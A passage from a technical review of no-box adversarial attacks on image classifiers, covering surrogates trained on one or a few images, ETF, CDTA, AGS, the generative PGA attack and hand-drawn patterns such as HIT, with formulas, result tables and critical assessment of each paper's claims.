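In the first layer, training on one photograph matched training on all of ImageNet with labels. In the second layer, DeepCluster did almost as well with one photograph as with all of ImageNet, but about five points worse than training with labels. The gap with labelled training then widened with every layer, to almost 30 points in the fifth. When BiGAN learned from one photograph, its features were also best in the early layers, scoring 20.4% in the first layer and 16.0% in the fifth.

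On ImageNet, strictly speaking, only the first layer learned as well from one image as from millions of labeled images, although the abstract by Asano and colleagues claims this for the first few layers. They also froze the first two layers that DeepCluster had learned from the photograph and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet with labels. The network reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 59.4% when every layer was trained with labels and 42.6% when the frozen layers had random weights. When they let the first two layers adjust as well, the accuracy gap from full training with labels disappeared.

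Most of this learning depends on the alterations. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a network on the drawing and measured its features on CIFAR-10. When the training set was 50,000 unaltered copies of the drawing, the second layer scored 56.2%, barely above the 55.5% for random weights. Random rescaling alone raised the score to 69.3%, and all the alterations together raised it to 72.3%, slightly more than the 70.1% for a network trained with labels on 50,000 real images.

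An attack transfers only if the surrogate and victim respond to a picture in similar ways. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because the surrogate's features could be useful yet differ from the victim's. It is somewhat reassuring that the filters learned from a single picture closely resembled those of a network trained with labels. Both sets consisted of edge detectors and blobs of colour.

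*The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano and Saeed, 2021) later trained a complete network on crops of a single picture, and it classified 69% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Its knowledge of categories came from a classifier already trained on labelled images, which scored every crop so that the new network could learn to reproduce the scores. An attacker could do this only by querying the victim or by using a model trained on similar data, which would defeat the purpose of a no-box attack. Later papers co-written by Asano tried other minimal sources. *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?* (2023) trains image encoders on one long unlabelled video, and *Scaling Backwards* (2024) pre-trains networks on slightly perturbed versions of a single fractal, a pattern generated by a formula.

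### A surrogate that can barely classify

In 2022, Sun and colleagues used this finding to design an attack. Their surrogate is a ResNet-18, a common classifier design with four stages, which they cut down to one block of layers per stage to reduce overfitting. They trained it on 1,000 labelled images from ImageNet's validation set, one per category, and randomly altered the images on each of 500 passes.

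This network classified 96.38% of its training images correctly, but only 2.36% of new ones. Random guessing would get 0.1% of new images right, and a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet's training images got 63.24%.

The attack therefore ignores the deeper layers. Let φ(x; w) stand for the features that the early layers, with weights w, compute from an image x. The attacker starts with a source image xₛ, picks a guide image x_g from a different category, and looks for

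x_adv = arg min d(φ(x_g; w), φ(x′; w)), subject to ‖x′ − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between two sets of features. If the source image shows a cat and the guide image a shark, the attacker changes the cat's pixels until the early layers produce features more like those of the shark.

If the victim's early layers respond like the surrogate's, the victim's deeper layers receive misleading features and turn them into a wrong label. The surrogate's deeper layers therefore do not need to work. Li and colleagues' attack with ILA alone was similar but used the output of an auto-encoder's whole encoder.

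Attacking the surrogate's early layers instead of its output lowered the victim models' accuracy much further. Seven victims trained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 66.99% on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, a PGD attack on the surrogate's output reduced this to 50.31%, a loss of 25% of their correct answers. A PGD attack on the early layers of the same surrogate reduced it to 26.69%, a loss of 60%, without extra images or further training.

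### Turning an error in the weights into a change to the image

The early layers of the surrogate and victim differ, even if they are similar. An altered picture may therefore match the guide image's features well on the surrogate but less well on the victim, and the attacker cannot measure the difference. To address this, Sun and colleagues treat an error in the surrogate's weights as if it were a change to the picture. Their method, Error TransFormer (ETF), is unrelated to vision transformers.

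The first layer multiplies the image by its weights w. Suppose that the victim's first-layer weights equal w + wA for some matrix A. Then

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax),

and if every later layer is the same in both networks,

φ(x; w + wA) = φ(x + Ax; w).

The left side of the identity gives the victim's features for the original picture, and the right side gives the surrogate's features for a slightly different picture. The same identity appears in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), which studies how well networks perform on new data after training.

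The identity is easier to see with single numbers. If the surrogate's weight is 2, the victim's is 2.2 and the input is 3, the surrogate computes 2 × 3 = 6 and the victim computes 2.2 × 3 = 6.6. Since 2.2 = 2 + 2 × 0.1, A is 0.1 and Ax is 0.3. Adding 0.3 to the surrogate's input gives 2 × 3.3 = 6.6, which matches the victim's value, so the change of 0.3 in the input is equivalent to the error of 0.2 in the weight.

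In practice, the attacker does not know A, and so cannot work out the right change. ETF prepares for the worst one up to a limit τ. It allows a shift Δₛ in the picture under attack and a shift Δ_g in the guide image, and the objective becomes

x_adv = arg min over x′ of [ max over Δₛ, Δ_g of d(φ(x_g + Δ_g; w), φ(x′ + Δₛ; w)) ],

where x′ must stay within ε of the source image and neither shift may exceed τ.

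The method alternates between two steps. The inner step looks for the shifts that drive the two sets of features furthest apart, and the outer step changes the image to bring the features back together. The shifts only guide the search and are not part of the finished image.

Suppose the features of candidate image P are at a distance of 1 from those of the guide image, but 3 after the worst shifts. For candidate Q, the distances are 1.4 and 2. An attacker without ETF would choose P because it is closer on the surrogate as it stands, while one using ETF would choose Q because it depends less on the surrogate's exact weights. Malik and colleagues also used a min-max scheme in 2022, but they used it to train the surrogate, whereas ETF changes the attack without changing the surrogate.

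### Where the derivation breaks down

The identity holds only if the surrogate and victim share every layer after the first, and none of the victims meets this condition. The layers of VGG-19, Inception v3 and MobileNet are arranged quite differently from those of a ResNet-18. Even ResNet-152, a larger model from the same family, has different weights.

The problem appears when we add a second layer to the numerical example, with a weight of 3 in the surrogate and 4 in the victim. The victim now computes 6.6 × 4 = 26.4, while the surrogate, with the corrected input of 3.3, computes 6.6 × 3 = 19.8. To reach 26.4, the surrogate would need an input of 4.4, a change of 1.4 instead of 0.3. Attacking only the early layers limits this problem, because few layers come between the first one and the features under attack, but it does not remove it.

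Even in the first layer, an exact correction usually does not exist. A standard ResNet applies 64 filters to overlapping patches of the picture, computing 802,816 features from the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Adjusting those 150,528 values is generally not enough to make all 802,816 features exactly right. Sun and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty in their appendix, where they note that the first layers of two networks usually differ in shape, suggest an approximation that would give them the same shape, and assume that the remaining error is negligible.

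ETF is therefore better understood as adding a safety margin than as reconstructing the victim's early layers. It favours images whose features stay close to the guide image's under small disturbances, and such images may well transfer better whatever the source of the disturbance.

One of the paper's experiments fits this reading better than it fits the derivation. Sun and colleagues applied a min-max scheme directly to the weights, which is the more literal way to prepare for an error in them. It left the victims at 29.81%, so it was weaker than the attack on early layers with no correction. If errors in the weights and changes to the picture were interchangeable, the two versions should have performed about equally well, unless one allowed much larger changes than the other. Sun and colleagues instead explain the result by noting that an attacker has a guide image to aim for but no "guide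 model" to show which way the weights should move.

### Results with a small surrogate

ETF strengthened the attack under every condition in the table below, which gives the victims' average accuracy under PGD attacks. The four ImageNet tests use the same seven victims, and the CIFAR-10 test uses four others. The limit on the perturbation's overall size is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 16/255.

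| Test | No attack | Attack on the surrogate's output | Attack on early layers | Early layers with ETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 0.1, 1,000 images | 66.99% | 50.31% | 26.69% | 17.37% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.1, 5,000 images | 66.99% | 56.06% | 23.19% | 16.31% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 66.99% | 58.80% | 47.58% | 42.61% |
| ImageNet, limit on overall size | 66.99% | 40.38% | 30.55% | 25.58% |
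| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 93.74% | 53.64% | 27.30% | 22.38% |

The figures in the top row are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about half a point, so chance cannot explain the differences between the attacks. The three attacks also ranked in the same order on all seven victims. MobileNet was the most vulnerable to ETF apart from SENet, with accuracy falling from 65.06% to 10.66%. DenseNet was the most resistant, with accuracy falling from 73.34% to 24.74%. Average accuracy under ETF was 17.37%, about three points higher than under a PGD attack on a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet.

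The improvement from 26.69% to 17.37% may not be due to ETF alone. When Sun and colleagues added ETF, they also replaced a plain distance between features with a contrastive loss. A contrastive loss generally rewards closeness to one example and distance from others, so it could have strengthened the attack by itself. They report no experiment that separates the two changes. The earlier step from 50.31% to 26.69% is also not perfectly controlled, because an attack on the output has no guide image, but the gap is so large that the choice of layer probably accounts for much of it.

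Like the attacks with auto-encoders, this one needs a large perturbation budget. Halving the budget to 0.05 cut the share of correct answers lost to the attack from 74% to 36% with ETF, and from 60% to 29% without it. The advantage of attacking the early layers over attacking the output also shrank, from 24 points to 11. These shares are approximate because Sun and colleagues seem to have measured clean accuracy on a different set of images. The paper lists exactly the same clean accuracy for 1,000 and for 5,000 images.

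They also combined each attack with three standard tricks for better transfer. The first adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous ones. The second randomly resizes the image before computing the gradient, and the third smooths the gradient so that it depends less on exact positions. Momentum lowered the victims' accuracy from 50.31% to 40.69% when the attack targeted the surrogate's output. None of the tricks lowered accuracy by more than two points when the attack targeted the early layers, and with ETF, none did better than plain PGD. This is probably because the tricks suppress quirks of the surrogate, and an attack that ignores the deeper layers already avoids most of them.

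A victim's owner might try to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. The paper's appendix reports tests of two detectors, either of which would catch nearly all of the images made with ETF. Given one natural and one adversarial image, the weaker detector would pick out the adversarial one 98.73% of the time if the attacker had used ETF, compared with 99.58% for a PGD attack on a fully trained surrogate. ETF made detection slightly harder, but these results contradict the appendix's conclusion that its images have a high probability of evading the detectors.

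### Which layers to attack, and what the surrogate needs

To find the best depth, Sun and colleagues ran the attack with ETF at six points in the ResNet-18, from the pooling step just after the first layer to the fully connected layer that produces the category scores. They published the results as a bar chart without exact values. The first of the four stages was enough for a strong attack, and including later stages did not improve it. The attack was much weaker at the fully connected layer. This agrees with the experiments on single pictures, where the features were increasingly worse than those of a fully trained network in deeper layers.

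Elaborate methods for attacking intermediate layers added little. With this surrogate, ILA, which Li and colleagues had relied on, reduced the victim models' accuracy to 24.63%, only two percentage points lower than the simple attack on early layers did. Another method, which also pushes features towards those of a guide image, reduced it to 26.81%.

Sun and colleagues normally apply ETF's shifts only to the input image. When they also allowed shifts in the features inside the network, the victims' average accuracy fell from 17.37% to 16.95%, but two of the seven became slightly more accurate. They suggested errors may accumulate with depth, and judged that the small gain did not justify the extra computation.

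The random alterations during training mattered much more. Without them, the surrogate with ETF left the victims at 35.50%, which is worse for the attacker than the normal surrogate, trained with the alterations but without ETF. Asano and colleagues had found the same dependence in a different setting, where a network learned almost nothing from a single picture until they rescaled, rotated and recoloured it. Sun and colleagues also obtained strong attacks from surrogates trained on fewer images, without labels or on data from another source.

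The design of the surrogate had a moderate effect. ETF reduced the victims' accuracy to 17.37% with the ResNet surrogate, 19.53% with a small VGG network and 23.61% with a SENet. Using the same type of network as the victim hardly helped. The SENet victim's accuracy fell to 6.73% with the SENet surrogate and 6.96% with the ResNet surrogate.

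## Experiments with self-supervised surrogates trained on a few thousand images

Thousands of images are easy to collect, but labelling them takes work and some knowledge of the victim model's categories. Several later no-box attacks therefore assume the attacker has more images but no labels. Prior-free Generative Attack (PGA), the strongest of them, uses 4,000 images, two hundred times as many as Li and colleagues allowed in 2020.

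How much looser this is in practice depends on how many photographs the attacker wants to alter. Li and colleagues altered 5,000 in their main test, and an attacker with that many already has more than PGA needs. An attacker who wants to alter only one would first have to collect thousands of others.

In July 2022, Malik and colleagues stopped using labels but kept to twenty images. That September, Sun and colleagues reported a variant of their own attack that used 1,000 unlabelled images drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. They trained a small surrogate with contrastive learning, as in SimCLR, and attacked its early layers with ETF as before. ETF adapts easily to unlabelled images because it uses features instead of category scores. The guide image only has to show a different subject from the image under attack, and a random pick from a thousand varied images nearly always does.

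### Better surrogates without labels

In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) did not limit themselves to a few images. (They are a different team from Li and colleagues, 2020.) They trained their surrogate, a ResNet-50, on all of ImageNet without labels. The attack still counts as no-box because none of the victim models were trained on ImageNet. They trained the sixteen victims from scratch on four other datasets, of comic books, flowers, birds and food. They left the 2020 attack out of their comparisons because its attacker has images from the victim's domain, which their rules forbid.

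They expected labels to make a surrogate worse in this setting, because a network trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories adapts to that task, which differs from the victim's.

Their training method starts from SimSiam. The network turns two altered copies of a picture into codes z₁ and z₂, and a small extra network, the predictor, turns these into p₁ and p₂. Training minimises

−½ · [sim(p₁, z₂) + sim(p₂, z₁)].

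Here sim is the cosine similarity, sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 if two codes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method treats z₁ and z₂ in this formula as constants when it computes the gradient, so the gradient pulls the predictions towards the codes and not the reverse.

Plain SimSiam produced a poor surrogate, even when trained on all of ImageNet. The table shows the average attack success rate on the four victims for each collection, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. All three surrogates were trained on ImageNet.

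| Victims' training data | Surrogate trained with labels | Plain SimSiam | CDTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 66.6% | 26.1% | 83.8% |
| Flowers | 11.3% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Birds | 64.8% | 17.8% | 81.6% |
| Food | 79.5% | 40.9% | 94.2% |

Li, Wu and colleagues blame the strong alterations that SimSiam applies to its training pictures, which they think leave the network with a poor balance between shape and texture. They removed the alterations most closely tied to colour, such as turning pictures grey. During training, they also placed a filter in front of the network to blur away fine detail, then removed it before the attack. They made both changes at once, so the figures do not show which helped more.

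The attack changes the picture x to x′ so as to maximise

Σ ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖ / ‖hₗ(x)‖ − sim(h(x′), h(x)).

The sum runs over several layers l of the surrogate, from its first stage to its final output. Each term measures how far a layer's output hₗ has moved relative to its original size. The last term turns the final code h away from its original direction. The search takes 30 steps per picture.

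A year later, Wang and colleagues trained the surrogate differently in AGS. Their network receives the usual two altered copies of a picture and a third copy with a slight adversarial perturbation, and learns to relate all three. Training also keeps the representation of the perturbed copy stable under alterations of different strengths.

### From a search to a generator

All the no-box attacks described so far run a new search for each picture. In a generative attack, the attacker instead trains a second network, the generator, in advance, and it can then turn any picture into an adversarial one in a single pass. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA, 2022) used only knowledge of ImageNet to train a generator to disrupt the low-level features of pictures, and aimed it at classifiers for unknown tasks.

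Earlier generative attacks relied on plentiful data or a pre-trained surrogate. *PGA*, a CVPR 2026 paper, presents the first one designed for attackers with neither. It trains a ResNet-18 from scratch on 4,000 unlabelled images, then freezes it and trains a generator against it on the same number of images. According to the paper, each stage fails in a characteristic way when data are scarce, so the method adds a safeguard to each.

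### The surrogate

*PGA* reports that training SimSiam on few images leads towards collapse, a useless solution in which every image gets the same code. The codes end up occupying only a small part of the available space. The surrogate's gradient then indicates only roughly which pixels matter, and gives little useful information to a generator that learns from it.

PGA makes the task harder in two ways. It first cuts several small crops from each picture in addition to the two large ones, so the network has to match a detail with the whole. The loss on unperturbed crops is the average over the set P of matched pairs,

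L_clean = (1/|P|) · Σ ℓ(v, u),

where ℓ(v, u) is the SimSiam loss for crops v and u.

The other addition is a small adversarial perturbation. PGA takes one of the large crops, x₁, and moves every pixel value one step in the direction that raises the loss:

x̃₁ = x₁ + τ · sign(∇L_clean).

FGSM with a tiny budget τ perturbs one crop. A second loss, L_robust, trains the network to match this perturbed crop with the others as well. The aim is a slightly robust surrogate, as in the training of Malik and colleagues.

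Adversarial training often breaks down with so few images, so PGA trains on unperturbed crops alone for the first 200 of its 500 passes through the data and then phases in the second loss. A likely reason is that an untrained network can easily ignore perturbations by ignoring the picture, whereas a network that can already tell pictures apart would lose that ability by doing so. PGA also keeps the perturbation small, with τ never above 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Malik and colleagues used a similar value, 2/255, and found that 8/255 weakened the attack.

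The finished surrogate's intermediate features were distributed more like those of ordinary pre-trained networks, which fits the idea that the schedule prevents collapse. But another experiment in the supplement to *PGA* suggests that collapse is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained surrogates by four methods and used BIA to train a generator against each surrogate. The table gives the average success rate on nine convolutional victims and on five others that were either vision transformers or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which mix information across the picture without convolutions.

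| Training of the surrogate | Nine convolutional victims | Five transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 51.78% | 30.11% |
| VICReg | 53.50% | 31.71% |
| SimSiam | 54.18% | 32.95% |
| PGA's method | 65.44% | 43.31% |

Collapse is probably not the main problem with SimSiam, because SimCLR and VICReg both have built-in protection against it and did slightly worse. The experiments with CDTA also suggest this, since SimSiam made a poor surrogate there even with more than a million images. The small perturbations probably also help for a more general reason, by making the surrogate slightly robust.

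### The generator

The generator G takes a picture x and outputs another picture. PGA keeps the difference between the two within the budget and adds it to the original:

x_adv = x + clip(G(x) − x),

where the clip operation limits each change to between −ε and ε, and a final step keeps the pixel values valid. Training leaves the surrogate fixed and adjusts only the generator. The basic loss, which comes from earlier generative attacks, is the similarity between the features of the altered and original pictures at some layer j of the surrogate:

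L_global = sim(fⱼ(x_adv), fⱼ(x)).

Lowering this loss makes the surrogate's features point in a different direction, but the generator can do that by damaging only a small part of the picture. Suppose the surrogate gives each of four regions the features (1, 0), and the generator changes those of one region to (0, 6) and leaves the others alone. The similarity over the whole picture falls from 1 to 0.24, but a victim that relies on the other three regions will still give the right answer.

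PGA therefore also divides the picture into K separate regions, passes each through the surrogate and averages the similarities:

L_region = (1/K) · Σ sim(fⱼ(x_adv,ₖ), fⱼ(xₖ)).

In the example, the regional similarities are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so this loss is still 0.75. The generator can lower it further only by changing the features of the other regions.

A third term makes the changes consistent from one region to the next. It compares the regions' Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of the surrogate's filters responds together, summed over all positions in a region. Suppose one filter gives the values 1 and 2 at two positions, and another gives 2 and 0. Their shared entry is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, and it stays 2 if the two positions trade places. A Gram matrix therefore describes the texture of a region and ignores its layout. By penalising differences between these matrices, PGA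 encourages the generator to produce a similar texture everywhere. The full loss is

L_global + α · L_region + γ · L_consistency,

with both weights set to 1.

According to *PGA*, generators trained on little data without the two extra terms converge on coarse or scattered patterns that miss much of the picture. The example images in its supplement show finer perturbations that cover the whole frame. A person could also draw an even texture across the whole picture without a surrogate, but PGA's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, do not include such a hand-drawn pattern.

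### Results, and what each stage adds

At a budget of 16/255, PGA fooled the nine convolutional victims 71.39% of the time on average, and the five transformers and MLPs 47.50% of the time. The surrogate is also a convolutional network, which may partly explain the gap. Success also varied widely between individual victims. In a harder test with 2,000 images, it ranged from 93.99% on the old network VGG-16 to 16.41% on the transformer Swin-B.

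*PGA* tests the two stages separately, starting from BIA's generator and a plain SimSiam surrogate.

| Surrogate | Generator's loss | Nine convolutional victims | Five transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SimSiam | Global term only | 54.18% | 32.95% |
| Plain SimSiam | All three terms | 62.11% | 39.36% |
| PGA's training | Global term only | 65.44% | 43.31% |
| PGA's training | All three terms | 71.39% | 47.50% |

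The better surrogate helps more than the better generator loss. On the convolutional victims, they add 11.3 and 7.9 points separately and 17.2 points together, so the gains mostly add up. A generator trained with neither addition still succeeded more than half the time on these victims, as the top row of the table shows. This suggests a milder problem than the fundamental conflict between generative attacks and a shortage of data described in the abstract of *PGA*.

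Four regions worked best. Success on convolutional victims was 68.96% with two regions and 67.52% with nine. For the transformers and MLPs, nine regions were slightly worse than no division, at 42.29% compared with 43.31%, possibly because very small regions cut objects into pieces the surrogate can't recognize. The weights of the two extra terms mattered less. When the researchers varied one weight at a time between 0.25 and 1.75, success on convolutional victims stayed between 67.05% and 70.51%, slightly below the result with the default weights.

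In all of these tests, the default setting scored highest on the same fourteen victims that produced the main result. An attacker who cannot query the victim cannot run such tests. The perturbations' starting point and maximum size are also sensitive and need tuning for each kind of picture. An attacker who had to guess these settings would probably do somewhat worse than 71%, and choosing the wrong layer would do the most damage to the result.

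### Which layer to attack

The supplement to *PGA* repeats the attack with features from five depths of the ResNet-18, which has four stages of layers after an initial convolution and pooling step.

| Features from | Nine convolutional victims | Five transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 39.00% | 21.61% |
| Stage 1 | 58.51% | 33.31% |
| Stage 2 | 71.39% | 47.50% |
| Stage 3 | 66.17% | 43.12% |
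| Stage 4 | 65.35% | 42.40% |

This differs from what Sun and colleagues found with ETF, where the first stage was enough and adding later ones didn't help. In PGA, stopping at the first stage is 13 points worse on convolutional victims, and even the last stage does better than the first. The way the two teams count stages doesn't explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues cut their ResNet-18 to one block of layers per stage instead of the standard two, which makes their first stage shallower than a standard ResNet-18's.

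A more plausible reason is that PGA's surrogate has learned something useful in its deeper layers. The surrogate used with ETF could barely classify new pictures, so its deeper layers were of little use to an attacker. PGA's surrogate was trained on four times as many pictures, with a task that is harder to solve by memorising them. Asano and colleagues saw a similar shift with RotNet, where training on 1,000 pictures instead of one improved the third layer more than the second. The number of images may not account for all of the difference, because the attacks also work differently. ETF pulls features towards those of a guide image, while PGA pushes them away from those of the original.

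One picture is enough to learn a good first layer, so an attack that needed only this layer would need hardly any data. Attacking the first pooling layer worked here, but it was a little over half as effective as attacking the second stage. The extra pictures seem to help by making somewhat deeper layers useful to attack.

### The older attacks under one protocol

The original papers tested their attacks on different victims and with different budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. *PGA* re-tests four earlier no-box attacks on the same fourteen victims with a budget of 16/255, along with three other generative attacks, CDA, GAPF and FACL, each using a surrogate trained by SimSiam. The figures below for the older no-box attacks come from a summary of *PGA* on the website Paper Notes, whose figures for PGA match those in the paper's supplement.

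| Attack | Makes the perturbation by | Nine convolutional victims | Five transformers and MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype auto-encoders and related surrogates, 2020 | Search | 37.87% | 16.42% |
| ETF, 2022 | Search | 39.59% | 23.17% |
| CDTA, 2023 | Search | 35.67% | 22.12% |
| AGS, 2024 | Search | 50.26% | 31.39% |
| CDA | Generator | 44.20% | 27.68% |
| BIA | Generator | 54.18% | 32.95% |
| FACL | Generator | 54.38% | 33.08% |
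| GAPF | Generator | 56.41% | 32.79% |
| PGA, 2026 | Generator | 71.39% | 47.50% |

The two oldest attacks did worse in the re-test than in their original papers, but a smaller budget seems to explain most of the apparent decline. The best attack of Li and colleagues removed 64% of correct answers in 2020, and ETF removed 74% in 2022, both with a budget of 0.1. The re-test used 16/255, or about 0.063. The older papers also contain results for smaller budgets. The 2020 attack removed 51% of correct answers at 0.08 and 11% at 0.03, and linear interpolation gives about 37% at 0.063, almost exactly the re-test figure. For ETF, interpolating between the results at 0.05 and 0.1 gives about 46%, somewhat above the 39.59% in the re-test. The agreement is rough because the victims and the measures of success differ, but the original results look broadly sound.

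The perturbation budget does not explain why CDTA scored lowest on the convolutional victims in the re-test. Li, Wu and colleagues also used 16/255, and they reported average success rates above 80% on three of their four datasets. Their victim models were trained on much smaller datasets than ImageNet, which may have made them easier to fool. CDTA was also designed for a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet. The re-test may have trained the surrogate on only 4,000 images, in which case it did not evaluate the method as designed.

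The number of images also matters for the 2020 attack, but the summary doesn't give it for any of the older methods. If each auto-encoder had twenty images, the 34-point gap between that attack and PGA reflects PGA's use of two hundred times as much data as well as its better method. If the auto-encoders had thousands, the comparison is fairer but provides little evidence about an attacker with twenty images. The re-test is therefore good evidence that PGA is the strongest known attack for someone with a few thousand images, but weak evidence about anyone with fewer.

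AGS was clearly the best of the four earlier no-box attacks, and the only one whose surrogate trained on adversarial perturbations. This fits PGA's ablation, where similar training produced the largest gain. But BIA with a plain SimSiam surrogate did better than AGS on both groups of victims without such training. PGA leads AGS by 21 points on the convolutional victims. BIA with the plain surrogate accounts for 4 of these points, the improved surrogate adds 11, and the regional and consistency terms add 6.

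A generator may transfer better because it has to learn one procedure that works on thousands of pictures. A separate search for each picture can exploit details of the surrogate that matter only for that picture, and the victim is unlikely to share them. The main practical advantage of a generator, however, is speed. Once trained, *PGA* makes an adversarial image more than a hundred times faster than the attacks that search. Training also takes little computation. With 4,000 images and 500 passes, the surrogate processes two million pictures, which is fewer than two passes through ImageNet's training set. The generator needs only ten passes through its 4,000 images and then works on any number of new photographs.

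## Control experiments with patterns drawn without any training

Every attack described so far trains a network on some images and then attacks that network. PGA, the strongest of them, covers each photograph with a fine, even texture. Plotting software can draw a texture like this without a surrogate or any images beyond the one being altered. Drawn patterns are therefore a natural control, because training a surrogate is worthwhile only if the resulting attack does more damage than they do.

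### How Hybrid Image Transformation works

Zhang and colleagues argue that a no-box attack should not depend on any model, and they built an attack that works without one. Hybrid Image Transformation (HIT) replaces the fine detail of a photograph with that of a drawn pattern. The idea comes from hybrid images, an optical illusion in which viewers see one picture up close and another from a distance.

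They chose fine detail because classifiers seem to depend on it. When they blurred test images slightly, ten ImageNet classifiers still recognised nearly all of them. With heavier blurring, the classifiers did better on the removed detail alone than on the blurred images. On one test picture, about three quarters of the filters in an early layer of Inception v3 responded more strongly to edges and textures than to plain areas.

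The attack has three steps. The attacker draws twelve concentric circles, shrinks the drawing and tiles it six by six over an area the size of the photograph. Next, the attacker blurs the photograph x to remove its fine detail, and subtracts a blurred copy of the pattern xₚ from the pattern itself to keep only its fine detail. The last step adds the two and clips the result to the perturbation budget:

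x_adv = clip(x ∗ G + λ · (xₚ − xₚ ∗ G)).

Here ∗ G stands for blurring with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The filter covers 17 by 17 pixels and has a standard deviation of 4. The weight λ is 1.

Suppose a pixel value is 120 in the photograph and 112 after blurring, and the budget is 16/255. If the pattern's fine detail is +60 at that point, the sum is 172, which clipping reduces to 136. If it is −60, the sum is 52, which clipping raises to 104. Where the pattern has no detail, the value stays at 112, so only the blurring changes the pixel. Strong lines in the pattern therefore use the full budget in both directions, which may be why raising λ from 1 to 10 did not improve the attack.

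### Tests of the three properties

Zhang and colleagues argue that an effective pattern should be regionally homogeneous (made of continuous lines or areas instead of isolated dots), repeating and dense. They tested each property at a budget of 16/255.

The first control experiment compared random noise with stripes. The random noise moves each selected value up or down by the full budget, and the direction is chosen independently for every pixel and colour. In the striped noise, the direction is the same across a whole row of pixels. Stripes fooled the victim models more often, and the difference grew as the noise covered more of the image. The results appear only as curves, without exact values.

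Simple arithmetic suggests why. If an early-layer filter adds up nine neighbouring values in a row, a stripe changes the sum by 9ε, whereas nine independent shifts partly cancel and typically change it by about 3ε. However, the stripes also shift all three colours together, while the random noise shifts each colour separately, so continuity along the row may not explain the whole difference.

The repetition experiment varied the number of copies of the circle pattern. The table gives attack success rates and their average over all ten victims.

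| Copies of the pattern | Average, photograph not blurred | Average, photograph blurred | ResNet-152, blurred | PNASNet, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.91% | 64.76% | 54.39% | 73.53% |
| 4 (2 × 2) | 76.97% | 80.44% | 71.29% | 85.21% |
| 9 (3 × 3) | 81.83% | 85.19% | 76.44% | 86.64% |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 83.43% | 87.40% | 82.69% | 86.18% |
| 25 (5 × 5) | 84.41% | 88.45% | 85.92% | 84.95% |
| 36 (6 × 6) | 84.72% | 88.67% | 87.62% | 82.12% |

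More copies strengthened the attack on average, but PNASNet was most vulnerable to nine copies. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of repetition, because fitting more copies into the same area makes the circles smaller and their lines thinner. Blurring the photograph before applying the pattern added about 4 points with 36 copies, so most of the effect comes from the drawn pattern.

To test density, Zhang and colleagues drew between one and twelve circles in each copy. Attack success rose quickly at first, levelled off after eight circles and peaked at twelve. Circles did better than squares or rhombuses, and they changed the features in the middle layers of the victim models the most. Zhang and colleagues leave open why circles work best.

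The kind of detail mattered a great deal. When fine detail from ordinary photographs replaced the drawing, the average success rate was 25.66% with a robin, 33.12% with a terrier, 36.61% with a mushroom and 39.01% with a flower head. This suggests that adding foreign detail is not enough. But photographs usually have less contrast than drawn lines, so their detail may also have changed the pixels less.

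### Results on ImageNet and on narrower tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested HIT on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten victims classified correctly. The average success rate was 98.13% at a budget of 25.5/255 and 88.67% at 16/255. At the larger budget, SENet, the most resistant victim, misclassified 93.61% of the altered photographs. At the smaller budget, success ranged from 70.31% on SENet to 98.31% on SqueezeNet, a very small network. The attack was much weaker on victims trained to resist adversarial images.

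An attacker without queries might do worse, because Zhang and colleagues chose the circles, the number of copies and the density by testing on the same ten victim models. The difference would probably be small, since any arrangement from 16 to 36 copies gave nearly the same average.

The attack often seems to work because the victim model classifies the added texture as an object. At 16/255, "shower curtain" accounted for 75.75% of ResNet-152's errors and 47.69% of MobileNet v2's. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fine detail in ImageNet's pictures of shower curtains contains similar repeating circles.

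The attack would then depend partly on the victim having a category that resembles the pattern. HIT was less successful on classifiers that distinguish species of birds, models of cars or types of aircraft, which have no such categories. At a budget of 10/255, it fooled nine of these victims 38.85% of the time on average. The average was 33.80% for birds, 43.04% for cars and 39.71% for aircraft, and the rates for individual victims ranged from 24.53% to 64.95%. The budget was also smaller than in the ImageNet tests, so the lack of a matching category may explain only part of the drop.

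A fixed pattern should be easier to defend against than one that changes with each photograph, because the victim's owner can prepare for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding their images to the training data, but report no test of this. They did test simple filters, and neither ordinary JPEG compression nor a light blur stopped the attack. A blur as wide as the one in HIT weakened the version with 36 copies, but strengthened the version with one large copy, because it removed detail from the photograph and left the thick lines.

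### Procedural noise

An earlier control used textures from computer graphics. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of procedural noise, formulas artists use to generate natural-looking surfaces such as clouds or wood.

Perlin noise starts from random directions at the points of a grid and blends smoothly between them. If S(x, y) is the resulting value at a point, the pattern used in the attack is

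sin(2π · φ · S(x, y)).

The sine turns the smooth surface into winding bands, and a larger φ makes the bands thinner. Gabor noise is the sum of many small, randomly placed patches of stripes, each patch fading towards its edges. Each kind has only four adjustable parameters.

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with random parameters, along with 10,000 patterns of random noise that moved every value up or down by the full budget of 16/255. They added each pattern to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for Inception v3, which misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. The last column, calculated from these figures, excludes those errors.

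| Pattern | Error rate, median pattern | Error rate, best pattern | Correct answers lost, median pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
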